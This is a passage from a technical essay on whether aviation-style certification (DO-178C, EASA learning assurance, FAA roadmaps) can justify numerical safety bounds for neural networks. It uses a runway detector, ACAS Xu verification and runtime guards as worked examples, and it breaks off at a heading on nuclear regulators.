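People have made this argument about conventional software for decades. According to a passage from DO-178 that Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993, the standard's drafters originally hoped to set numerical requirements. They examined techniques for estimating the probability that errors remain after verification, decided that none gave results they could trust to the level required, and left the numbers out. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that a very low failure probability was necessary but, because nobody could prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Some readers called this interpretation a caricature.

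By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that others were using arguments like theirs to justify the status quo. These people argued that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, DO-178B was right to certify software without that demonstration. Daniels and Tudor defend the practice similarly. They cite both 1993 papers on infeasibility and appeal to nearly 30 years of service under DO-178B and its successor. They add that formal proof is now practical enough to provide evidence of safety before software enters service.

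Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2022 that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a vague statistical argument. To make it properly, someone would have to show that most of these systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that they did so because their developers complied with the standard. This would give a rough probability that the next aircraft type will also meet the target. Littlewood and Strigini expect that it would almost certainly still leave too high a chance of catastrophe over the type's lifetime, until testing and operation had reduced it.

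The infeasibility results show only that a certain kind of evidence is missing. Someone who has to decide without it can drop the requirement, reject the system, or accept the system and acknowledge the doubt, and the results don't show which choice is best. Defenders of DO-178B therefore need the further premise that the remaining evidence is good enough. The service record gives some support to this premise, but it comes from conventional programs whose developers worked under the standard.

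### The number still applies to the aircraft

Aviation regulators exempt software from failure-rate requirements, but within a scheme that sets numerical limits for the aircraft. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the traditional engineering of critical systems into eight steps. Engineers set acceptable failure rates in the fourth, before specifying the system in detail or verifying the software. The exemption makes sense only within that scheme, because the severity classes that determine the aircraft's limits also determine how much scrutiny each program gets.

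An AI developer who wanted the same exemption would have to accept the rest of the scheme, including a target for the whole system and an analysis of its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer does not know where people will use it. None of the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined proposed making up for a weakly assured model with a separate, strongly assured component.

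This reply is limited because the aircraft's 10⁻⁹ requirement excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software wherever engineers otherwise quantify risk, since a limit from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft should cover every cause of a crash, including design mistakes. An aircraft can therefore meet the requirement and still carry a software risk that nobody has estimated. Aviation does set numerical limits, but Russell cannot use it as an example of an industry that puts a justified bound on everything that might go wrong.

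### Deciding without a demonstration

Littlewood and Strigini drew a different conclusion from the infeasibility of confirming such a requirement than the defenders of DO-178B did. In their view, an authority that cannot do so may keep the system out of service, allow it into service with limited confidence that it is safe enough, or set a less strict requirement, at least for the system's first years. The decision would then openly concern how much risk society will accept, and nobody would have to claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

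If critics are right that process certification accepts too little evidence, current practice in aviation is a weak precedent. A regulator who accepted too little evidence for one technology, and was lucky or had good engineers, has no reason to do the same for another.

A lower requirement can still be sensible if the system reduces an existing risk. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. Fly-by-wire software likewise offers some protection against pilot error, which the designer can weigh against the risk the software adds. This argument is much harder to make for the systems that worry Russell most, because a developer would have to show that they reduce some comparable risk of extinction.

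Limited confidence can matter a great deal to the people on board, as Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows with invented figures. Suppose 90 per cent of newly certified airliner types have an accident rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10 per cent turn out much worse, at 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new type accepts a risk of up to

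0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³ per flight.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the certification was wrong, and accident-free service soon reduces it. Only about four in 100,000 bad types would complete 1,000 flights without an accident, so by then the risk is down to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Less severe flaws take longer to rule out. If the bad types had an accident rate of 10⁻⁵, the initial risk would be only about 10⁻⁶, but 100,000 safe flights would do no more than halve it.

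A second line of evidence can also lower the risk. If the manufacturer can show that the accident rate is no worse than 10⁻⁴ even if its main claim is wrong, the initial risk in the first example falls a hundredfold, to about 10⁻⁵. Strigini uses this to explain why regulators are right to welcome evidence that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. An AI developer who has little confidence in a model could benefit in the same way from an independent safeguard.

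Improvement through service experience depends on surviving the early failures. TIME added an editor's note to LeCun's interview stating that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers over the years. After a crash, investigators can find the cause and airlines can ground that type of aircraft. Nobody could do the equivalent after the kind of failure Russell has in mind.

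### Whether software numbers are worth claiming

If nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers might do better to stop claiming it. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect oppose any use of numbers for design faults, because they think it wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves. These critics tend to be dissatisfied with existing methods too, and want better ones that don't use numbers.

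Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, would drop the most extreme claims. He considers three ways organisations try to support them. Some set a target level of safety and argue that they have met it, but when the target is stricter than one accident per million hours, he and his colleagues look for mistakes in the argument and always find some. Others follow a development process, although he knows of no reliable correlation between following one and the quality of the product. A third group uses mathematical logic, which he favours because it eliminates whole classes of errors.

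But even the best developers leave some faults. One company delivered a 100,000-line smart-card system with 0.04 defects per thousand lines, or about four defects in total, which was among the best results Ladkin knew of. None of the three approaches can support claims of an ultra-low rate of dangerous failure, and Ladkin writes of such claims that it is "best simply to give them up".

Rob Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks engineers give up too easily on quantifying reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that even an estimate good to within a factor of ten can help them decide which part of a system to improve. His team built an automatic test rig for a control algorithm already in use. The rig ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so with 32 cores it would take less than eight minutes to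 run the 4.6 million tests needed to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. The tests support that figure only if they reflect real use and the rig checks the answers correctly.

Some programs are small enough to test completely. Ashmore describes one that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes about 134 million possible inputs. The same 32 cores could try them all in less than four hours, but adding three more 8-bit numbers would increase the time to about 7,000 years. For a larger program that only has to trigger a shutdown, testers might still be able to try every input that should trigger it. Ashmore accepts that real-time software poses particular problems and that standards are unlikely to require quantified evidence, because the methods don't suit every program. He worries that a developer who merely follows the standard will miss the cases where the methods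 would work.

Ladkin and Ashmore disagree less than it first appears. Ladkin rejects figures that nobody can support, but he has since defended statistical evaluation of software under suitable conditions. Ashmore wants figures that tests can support, which are usually far from 10⁻⁹. A reasonable policy consistent with both views is to claim a number when there is evidence for it and otherwise to state that the evidence is missing. Ladkin can hold his view without trusting AI. Ladkin (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, calls Russell one of the most cogent commentators on the subject and expects technical standards, perhaps backed by law, to constrain AI in safety-related systems.

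### What aviation asks for instead

The argument from aviation shows only that developers of Level A software do not have to prove a failure rate. They still have to satisfy all 71 objectives, and the argument gives no reason to think that a neural network could meet them. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that one could, because verification depends largely on understanding how an implementation works in every circumstance.

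Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, even use the infeasibility results against AI. They hold that AI is software, so safety-critical AI needs as much assurance as other safety-critical software. Since testing alone cannot provide it, developers must either know or control what happens inside the AI, or arrange for something else to keep the system safe. The results that justify certifying flight software without a measured failure rate thus also mean that an AI developer cannot rely on test scores in place of other evidence.

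For the second option, Winther and Fredriksen describe adding AI to a plant that already has trusted control software. The AI runs the plant while a monitor watches the plant's condition and can return control to the old software. Engineers then have to show that the monitor will act before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old software can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can block the recovery. They don't need a failure rate for the AI, which could even keep learning while it runs the plant. The approach does require a trusted fallback and enough time to switch to it.

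Two of Russell's premises are therefore false for flight software: that safety-critical industries require a numerical bound, and that the developer must justify it before the software enters service. His claim that nobody can justify a very low bound for deep learning is unaffected, because aviation's practice does not provide one.

He can also still insist that potentially catastrophic AI should meet such a bound, if he argues from the scale of the harm and the weakness of the other evidence instead of from aviation's example. Likewise, if his opponents want AI to be exempt from the bound, as aviation software is, they have to offer evidence about a trained network that can take the place of the requirements, reviews and tests behind an airliner's code.

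## The view that deep learning lacks something other than a number

An aviation authority can approve a flight-control program without being given a failure rate, partly because engineers can explain, one requirement at a time, why the program does what it should. Nobody can explain a trained network this way, and some safety engineers consider this the main obstacle to certifying one. If they are right, an authority would still have good reason to reject deep learning even if it dropped every numerical limit.

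### Understanding why a design works

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for this view in a report they revised in June 2025. Designers of flight controls and reactor shutdown systems rely mainly on keeping faults out. Tests cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, so most of the confidence must come from "near-complete understanding" of the system. Engineers need to know how it works, what hazards it creates, how the design removes or limits each hazard, and how they can be sure the finished system follows the design. Someone must also write down why each important property holds, so that others can challenge the reasoning.

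For the pitch-control program, such a reason might be that one line of code compares every command with the 10-degree limit before the command reaches the actuator. A reviewer can read that line and check whether any command could bypass it. A trained network has no such line, and its behaviour depends on weights, the numbers that multiply signals passing between artificial neurons. Training adjusts these weights, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs on a set of examples are good enough. Developers hope that the network will handle similar inputs correctly, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method that guarantees it. They conclude that keeping faults out cannot at present be the main way to make machine learning safe, and they call the proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative.

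Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers can explain some of what happens inside a network by linking particular concepts to clusters of neurons, but they consider this well short of what assurance needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes monitoring the internal features of a network that locates runways. The paper still describes a full account of a modern network as out of reach, because the calculations are too entangled for anyone to explain every decision.

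Authorities license human pilots without understanding their brains, which counts somewhat against this view. People do sometimes trust what they cannot explain, though usually with a second pilot in the cockpit. But examiners know from long experience how people fail, and a neural network that passes the same test may fail in ways no person would. Also, no one claims that a single pilot makes a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours.

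### Trusting the network or depending on it less

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways of using a component that nobody fully understands, such as a neural network. From what they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers improve the network through careful training, fine-tuning and automated checks, and claim that it is safe enough. From the dependability perspective, engineers assume that the network will sometimes fail, and surround it with simpler guards so that safety depends on the network as little as possible. Engineers used similar methods years ago to put commercial software of uncertain quality into critical equipment.

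Many designs fall in between, depending on how much the safety case relies on the network's own quality. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to rely on it very little. They complain that advocates of the trustworthiness perspective often misjudge both the possible harm and the confidence needed to rule it out.

Perception is hard to guard because the guard also needs accurate information about the surroundings. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. During the last 5.6 seconds its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, so it never correctly predicted her path. Even a flawless guard would have been little help if it had checked the car's planned path against the same faulty data. A system that finds runways in camera images has the same problem unless another instrument can check its output.

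### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In 2016 the FAA began looking for a small set of properties that would justify certifying any product that had them all. By 2019, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), it had settled on three, known as the Overarching Properties:

1. **Intent:** the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to what people want the system to do.
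2. **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to the defined functions, under foreseeable operating conditions.
3. **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined functions do not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

According to the white paper, these are too abstract to be a means of compliance by themselves, but they help to show where a network differs from an ordinary program. The runway detector in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), for example, receives an image from a camera on the front of an aircraft and predicts where the runway's corners are, so that the aircraft can estimate its own position while landing itself. The researchers tested it on images from a flight simulator, at distances of 0.1 to 4 nautical miles and approach angles of 1 to 7 degrees.

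The detector's intent is easy to state in physical terms. It should locate the runway's corners to within some tolerance, and report nothing if no runway is in view. The software in the Warsaw accident also had a specification of which landing-gear signals counted as being on the ground, and engineers could compare this with what the aircraft needed. The detector's signals are pixels, and nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show the corner of a runway, which is the main reason to use a network. The developer therefore has a requirement and many examples, but no specification that anyone could check against the requirement.

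Without a specification, the developer can check correctness only on images for which someone already knows the answer. The foreseeable conditions also include low sun on wet asphalt and a runway half cleared of snow, and simulated images provide little evidence of how the system performs in conditions that the simulator renders poorly.

Innocuity is even harder to show. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that needs a few trigonometric functions but includes a whole library of them. Its developer can show that the unused functions do no harm, perhaps because nothing calls them. A neural network, however, uses most of its weights to process every image, so nobody can set aside the parts that the task does not require.

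*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) nevertheless organises an assurance argument for a learned controller around the three properties. The properties can structure such an argument, but the developer still has to find the evidence.

### The runway detector under DO-178C

DO-178C requires much more specific evidence. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) worked through the standard's objectives for a related system that uses neural networks to read airport signs. If the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, the system can warn the crew or apply the brakes. They assigned it Level C, the level for major failure conditions.

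Reviewers can check a runway detector's written requirements, but they can't be sure the requirements are complete. Dmitriev and colleagues also treat the training and test images as requirements, since these determine what the network does, and they list the conditions the images must include: three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways position. That makes 1,296 combinations, but the table that links images to requirements covers only 552 images. Every condition can therefore appear in the images while more than half of the combinations do not. The requirements don't include covering every combination, and nobody knows which of the missing ones would cause the network to make errors.

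Developers can also state a requirement as a performance threshold. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) does this and adds a confidence interval to show how precise the measurement is. For the runway detector, the requirement might be that 99 per cent of the corners are within two pixels of their true positions. DO-178C's drafters left failure rates out of software certification, but a requirement of this kind sets a tolerated error rate.

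According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the DO-178 process breaks down when developers have to trace requirements to code, because they cannot turn a network's requirements into particular lines of code. They cannot trace a requirement to particular weights either. If they retrain a detector to work better in fog, weights throughout the network may change, including those it uses in clear weather.

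Developers can, however, trace requirements to data. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged their images, so an engineer can find the 48 that satisfy the requirement for snow. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had proposed similar links, along with a record of each version of the network and how much its performance improved. A reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, praised that record but objected that links to training data give no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection seems right, since the links are evidence that the developer considered snow but not that the detector can find runways in it.

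Dmitriev and colleagues count the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. It literally qualifies, because a programmer can implement a list of layers and weights without making any further decisions. But a reviewer can't read the weights and judge whether they serve the purpose above them, as they could with the low-level requirements of ordinary software, so Dmitriev and colleagues test the network instead. The helicopter study adds limits on the values that intermediate layers may produce and calculates whether the network stays within them. An engineer can check such a limit without knowing what the values represent.

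Programmers have to report the design decisions they add themselves, but training adds many without recording them. For instance, a detector might learn to depend on the white markings at the end of the runway. Safety engineers would want to know that, because snow can cover the markings, but nobody can extract a reliable list of such dependencies from the weights.

The code that runs a simple neural network for finding runways in photographs consists mostly of loops that multiply, add and replace negative results with zero. The only decision that depends on the image is whether a number is negative. Because that decision has a single condition, MC/DC, the strictest coverage criterion in DO-178C, only requires tests in which it comes out true and false. One photograph can produce both results thousands of times. If somebody scrambled the network's weights, the program would still reach full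 coverage but would no longer find runways.

Code that tests fail to execute can reveal a problem in ordinary software, but running almost any image through a neural network executes all of the code. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore left code coverage out of their study as unrepresentative, and they found no relevant measure of how thoroughly tests cover the network itself.

**No unintended function.** In an ordinary program, an unrequested function usually has code of its own, which reviewers can find. A neural network's unwanted responses come from the same weights as its correct ones. Bloomfield and Rushby cite experiments in which changes too small for people to see drastically changed an image classifier's answer, and small stickers caused traffic signs to be misread. Developers would not have found these responses by measuring code coverage. They can search for more, but they cannot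 show that none remain.

Dmitriev and colleagues still conclude that their sign reader can reach Level C. They analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D, leaving out routine ones such as planning. They met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the network instead of the final program. They use the system's architecture to justify the other five, though their table supports this for only four. The fifth requires an analysis of how parts of the program exchange data and control. They say ordinary methods could satisfy this objective, but they did not carry out the analysis.

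The four objectives concern decisions added during design, tracing the design to the requirements, coverage of the low-level requirements, and coverage of the code. To meet any of them in the usual way, engineers have to know what particular parts of the software are for. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's diagnosis fairly well, although the study covers a different kind of detector and only one level.

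The architecture makes up for the gap with two different networks, trained by different people on images from different simulators, and a monitor that blocks the output if they disagree. The networks must report the same sign, and the boxes they draw around it must overlap enough. The researchers chose the overlap threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. At that threshold, two boxes of equal size can pass while sharing just under half their area. The monitor cannot detect a mistake that both networks make. Separate development does not ensure that failures are independent, as Knight and Leveson's students showed.

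Level D is easier because it requires little evidence about the software's internals. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) found that neither traceability nor the difficulty of verifying a network prevents a developer from meeting Level D's objectives. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues reported in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026) that studies had shown compatibility with the existing process only up to Level C, and only for selected applications. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above Level C. A detector that helps an aircraft land itself would probably fall there.

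### Networks with an exact specification

Some networks do have a specification that an engineer can check them against. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table, which took up more than 2 gigabytes even after they removed some entries. Researchers then trained networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the networks gave unsafe advice in some situations where the table did not.

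There are 45 of these networks. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), each takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called a ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

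*Reluplex* (2017) presented a program that could prove statements about networks of this size, roughly ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. An engineer specifies a range of situations and an advisory that the network must never give in them. The program then searches for an input that breaks this rule. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, including those nobody tested.

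A toy network shows how such a proof works. Suppose its input x lies between −1 and 1, its two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is a + b. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, the engineer can split the inputs into two cases. If x is zero or positive, b is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

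A network of 300 neurons, each either on or off, could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent and repairs them as it goes, so it splits the on and off cases only when necessary. Other tools save time by approximating. In the toy network, a quick tool might use only the fact that a and b are each at most 1 to calculate that the output is at most 2. This is true but does not prove the rule, because it ignores that a and b cannot both be positive.

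The same trade-off arises with the real networks. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) compares the exact and approximate methods on one ACAS Xu property. For one network, the exact method confirmed the property in about half an hour, while the approximate method took about half a minute and could not confirm it. For another network, both methods confirmed it within ten seconds.

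Researchers now use these networks as a standard test for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes ten properties to be checked. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

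*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that exact verification is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, because the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids an explosive growth in work in the worst cases. That seems too sweeping, since the competition includes some much larger networks. But the questions about those networks are narrow:

| Network in the competition | Parameters | Question for the verification tools |
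|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Can the network give unwanted advice anywhere in a stated range of situations? |
| Estimator of how long aircraft parts will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | Does the estimate stay within an expected range, or move in the right direction as the inputs change? |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does an image keep its label if every colour value changes by at most 1/255? |
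| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Does an image keep its label when somebody alters anything from one pixel to all of them? |

The organisers set these problems, but the tools do not necessarily solve all of them. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem. The tools can also have bugs, which the organisers try to catch by including some problems with known answers.

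The problem closest to runway detection uses a cut-down object detector and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. A tool has to show that the detector still finds the same object after small changes to the image. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people need accuracy from perception, not this kind of robustness. A detector that mistook a taxiway for a runway after every small change to the image would be robust but still wrong.

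For ACAS Xu, developers can aim for complete agreement with the table. Christensen and colleagues, of the German Aerospace Center, checked networks against every table entry in two simplified, open-source versions, one that turns the aircraft and one that makes it climb or descend. On average the networks matched 99.65 per cent of the entries in the turning version and 97.77 per cent in the other. The researchers stored the exceptions in a small additional table, which overrides the network. The combined systems always agree with the original tables and take up about 5 and 223 megabytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes for a full table.

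This guarantee covers only the points listed in the tables, but real aircraft also encounter situations between those points. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The real systems are also much bigger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries, compared with about 54,000 in their turning version. Conventional engineering still has to determine whether the table's advice is good.

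Even so, the result qualifies Bloomfield and Rushby's argument. Engineers understand these weights no better than a runway detector's, but they do not need to, because they can compare every listed answer with the right one. When a specification is exact and manageable, engineers can check the network exhaustively instead of understanding how it works. A runway detector, however, would need a table with an entry for every image its camera could produce. Even for colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, with 256 levels of each colour, the number of entries would have more than 19,000 digits.

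## The view that adapted standards can certify machine learning

Aviation regulators expect to approve systems like runway detectors, even though engineers cannot check them against a table of right answers. They want to keep the process they use for conventional software and replace only the parts that a trained network cannot satisfy. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) argues that this can work under existing American rules, which require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function and manufacturers to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. The FAA applied these rules when software first came into aircraft, and it expects them to be adequate for trained networks too.

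In the FAA's view, the industry lacks an accepted way to comply. Training leaves a gap between the general requirements and the code, because nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. The hazard assessment above the gap and the methods for checking the ordinary code below it can stay much as they are.

This applies only to what the FAA calls learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service. Learning AI keeps changing in flight, so there is no fixed version to approve. In 2024 the FAA expected learning AI to remain a research subject for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for learned AI in highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years.

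### Where the work stands in late 2026

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper offers a first set of objectives, which EASA can invoke in a certification project but does not regard as definitive guidance. It covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight. EASA will at first accept networks only up to Level C for supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers, and only Level D for unsupervised learning, in which they do not.

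EASA proposed a third issue in June 2026 and allowed ten weeks for comments. The proposal also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems that act with little or no human supervision.

Binding European rules are further off. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include the second proposal in the list of recent work it gave a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

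The closest equivalent to DO-178C for machine learning is a draft that SAE International, an American engineering society, calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their joint committee has existed since 2019, and Pai explains that it wants regulators to accept the document as a means of compliance. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, the committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

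The first edition will cover only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and developers may not use it for aircraft software above Level C. It also excludes reinforcement learning, information security and human factors, which the committee plans to treat in separate reports. For air traffic control, the draft allows software at the second-highest European assurance level, which EASA's concept paper initially rules out.

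### Learning assurance step by step

EASA calls its main addition learning assurance. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". The component must also handle disturbances and inputs that were not in its training data. A developer of the runway detector would follow roughly these steps.

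The developer begins by defining the operating conditions. For the whole landing system, these might include the airports where pilots may use it and the weather they may use it in. The network and the processing around it need a more exact description, with limits on distance and approach angle. The developer also has to work out what happens outside these limits, since a network can return a plausible runway position for a photograph of a motorway.

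The developer then requires that the images represent the operating conditions and have correct labels. If the surveyed coordinates of one runway are off by 20 metres, every label calculated from them is wrong, and a network that learns those labels perfectly will be wrong too. A developer may include extra fog in the training images so that the network learns to handle it, but the images used to estimate the error rate must include fog as often as pilots will meet it, or the developer must correct for the difference.

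During training, the developer needs a network flexible enough to learn the task but not so flexible that it memorises the examples. This is one reason the next step tests the network on images that were not used in training. The statistics are the same as for conventional software, no matter how hard the weights are to interpret. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most one in 1,000, the tester needs 4,600 landings without an error, or about 10,000 if up to three errors are allowed. The calculation requires a fair sample of landings that nobody has used to choose between networks. If a team tries 50 networks on the same test images and keeps the best, it has partly fitted its choice to those images.

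Developers usually train a network on large computers and then convert it to run on aircraft hardware, which may store the weights with fewer digits. Verification therefore has to cover the converted version. The FAA regards this as entirely traditional work, because by then the network is a fixed mathematical function that programmers have to implement correctly.

After approval, the operator and manufacturer record how the detector performs and watch for changes in its surroundings, such as new runway lights that look different on camera. If the manufacturer retrains the network to handle such a change, the new version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA admits that this limits how often manufacturers can update a network, even when service data quickly reveal a weakness.

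### A measured error rate

These steps produce measured failure probabilities, which aviation has never required of conventional software. EASA's concept paper acknowledges that the reliability of ordinary software is "not quantified per se", but it calls for developers of machine-learning components to choose measurements that give an empirical probability for each failure mode relevant to safety. The runway detector might need three such figures: how often it puts the runway in the wrong place, how often it misses a runway, and how often it reports one that isn't there.

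Pai thinks this contradicts the agency's position on software. The draft standard seems to contain the same tension. The committee's slides describe a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on meeting thresholds and some errors are accepted, but they also state that a deployed model is software and is simply correct or incorrect. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements, including its permitted error rate. A runway detector would then be correct if it misplaced the runway no more often than its requirements allow.

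EUROCAE's page also cites AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" as a reason to treat it differently. That seems wrong for the networks in the draft standard, which no longer change and should give the same answer whenever they receive the same image. As with conventional software, the uncertainty is about which input they will receive next.

A better reason for the unequal treatment is that programmers can normally correct a fault found in flight-control code, while developers may be unable to fix a network that misreads one image in 1,000 without causing other errors. They then have to decide how many errors to accept, and errors this frequent are practical to count. Regulators are therefore moving closer to Russell's demand for numbers, though the numbers they can get from testing a network are far from the ones he wants.

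### What a guard has to cover

Suppose tests show that the detector gives a dangerously wrong position on one landing in 1,000. Suppose also that each flight lasts an hour and includes one landing. A separate guard compares the detector's answer with another source and tells the crew to abandon the landing if the two disagree. Then

chance of an undetected error = chance that the detector errs × chance that the guard misses the error when the detector errs.

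The limits for each severity class determine how good the guard must be.

| Severity of an undetected error | Limit per one-hour flight | Share of the detector's errors the guard may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | All of them |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in a million |

A guard that misses one error in 100 seems good enough for a major failure condition, provided that rate holds on the landings where the detector errs. If engineers measured the rate under ordinary conditions, they can use it only by assuming independence, meaning that the guard does no worse on those landings than on others.

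Low sun could easily make that assumption false. Imagine that one landing in 100 is into low sun, that the detector errs on a tenth of these landings, and that it never errs otherwise. Its overall rate is still one in 1,000. If the guard uses a second camera and misses half the errors in low sun, both will fail on

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1 landing in 2,000.

That is 50 times the limit, even though the guard may miss only one error in 100 when engineers test it across all conditions. The sun would not affect a guard that uses satellite navigation, but such a guard might still share a fault with the detector, for instance if both relied on the same incorrect runway survey.

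Errors within the detector can also be linked, because successive images are almost identical and an error in one will probably recur in the next. If the detector receives ten images a second, a designer might ignore any error that does not persist for five images. Multiplying five error rates of one in 1,000 together gives one in a thousand trillion, which would make a guard unnecessary, but that calculation assumes the errors are independent. It is safer to count the whole landing as a single use.

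It is also hard to measure how reliably the guard catches the detector's errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, a tester would have to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the detector makes one error per 1,000 landings, that takes about 300,000 landings, as many as it would take to test the detector and guard together against the limit of 10⁻⁵. Testers can save time by feeding the guard false positions, but then they have to show that these resemble the detector's real errors.

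Regulators still favour guards. EASA's framework acknowledges that developers may be unable to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective, and may have to address the remaining risk another way. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) describes conventionally developed safety monitors that would limit the behaviour of the whole system. The FAA, however, asks how confident anyone can be that a backup is safe, and why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the main system. A reasonable answer for the runway detector is that the guard can instruct the crew to climb away but cannot land the aircraft.

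The crew could also guard against the detector's errors, but a pilot who has watched it work on hundreds of landings may be slow to doubt it. EASA's 2026 paper warns that operators may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

For now, even an excellent guard may not be enough to qualify a network for the most critical functions. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level because an independent one backs it up. EASA's concept paper doesn't allow such reductions for items inside a machine-learning component. The bottom two rows of the table therefore seem unattainable in Europe currently, regardless of the arithmetic.

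### What regulators have approved

Neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's 2026 paper names a neural network that the agency has approved for use in flight. In 2024 the FAA was reviewing many applications of machine learning and negotiating criteria with each company in issue papers. EASA has worked through examples with industry, but these are not approvals. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) presents joint work by EASA and the company Daedalean, and the concept paper uses a visual landing system from that work as one of its examples.

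The FAA gives one loose precedent, the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance (ACAS X), which it says use risk models developed through machine learning. But ACAS Xu, a member of this family, was designed around a table of advice that engineers can inspect. Such a system avoids most of the difficulties with a trained network, so accepting it does little to show that an authority could accept the runway detector.

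The FAA wants networks to be used first where a failure would do little damage, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones. It suggests that Level D may be appropriate for a system on a small drone even if its failure could cause a loss of control. The same failure in an airliner would call for Level A. Regulators may therefore approve an early network more because they accept the consequences of its failure than because they have confidence in it.

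### Nuclear regulators

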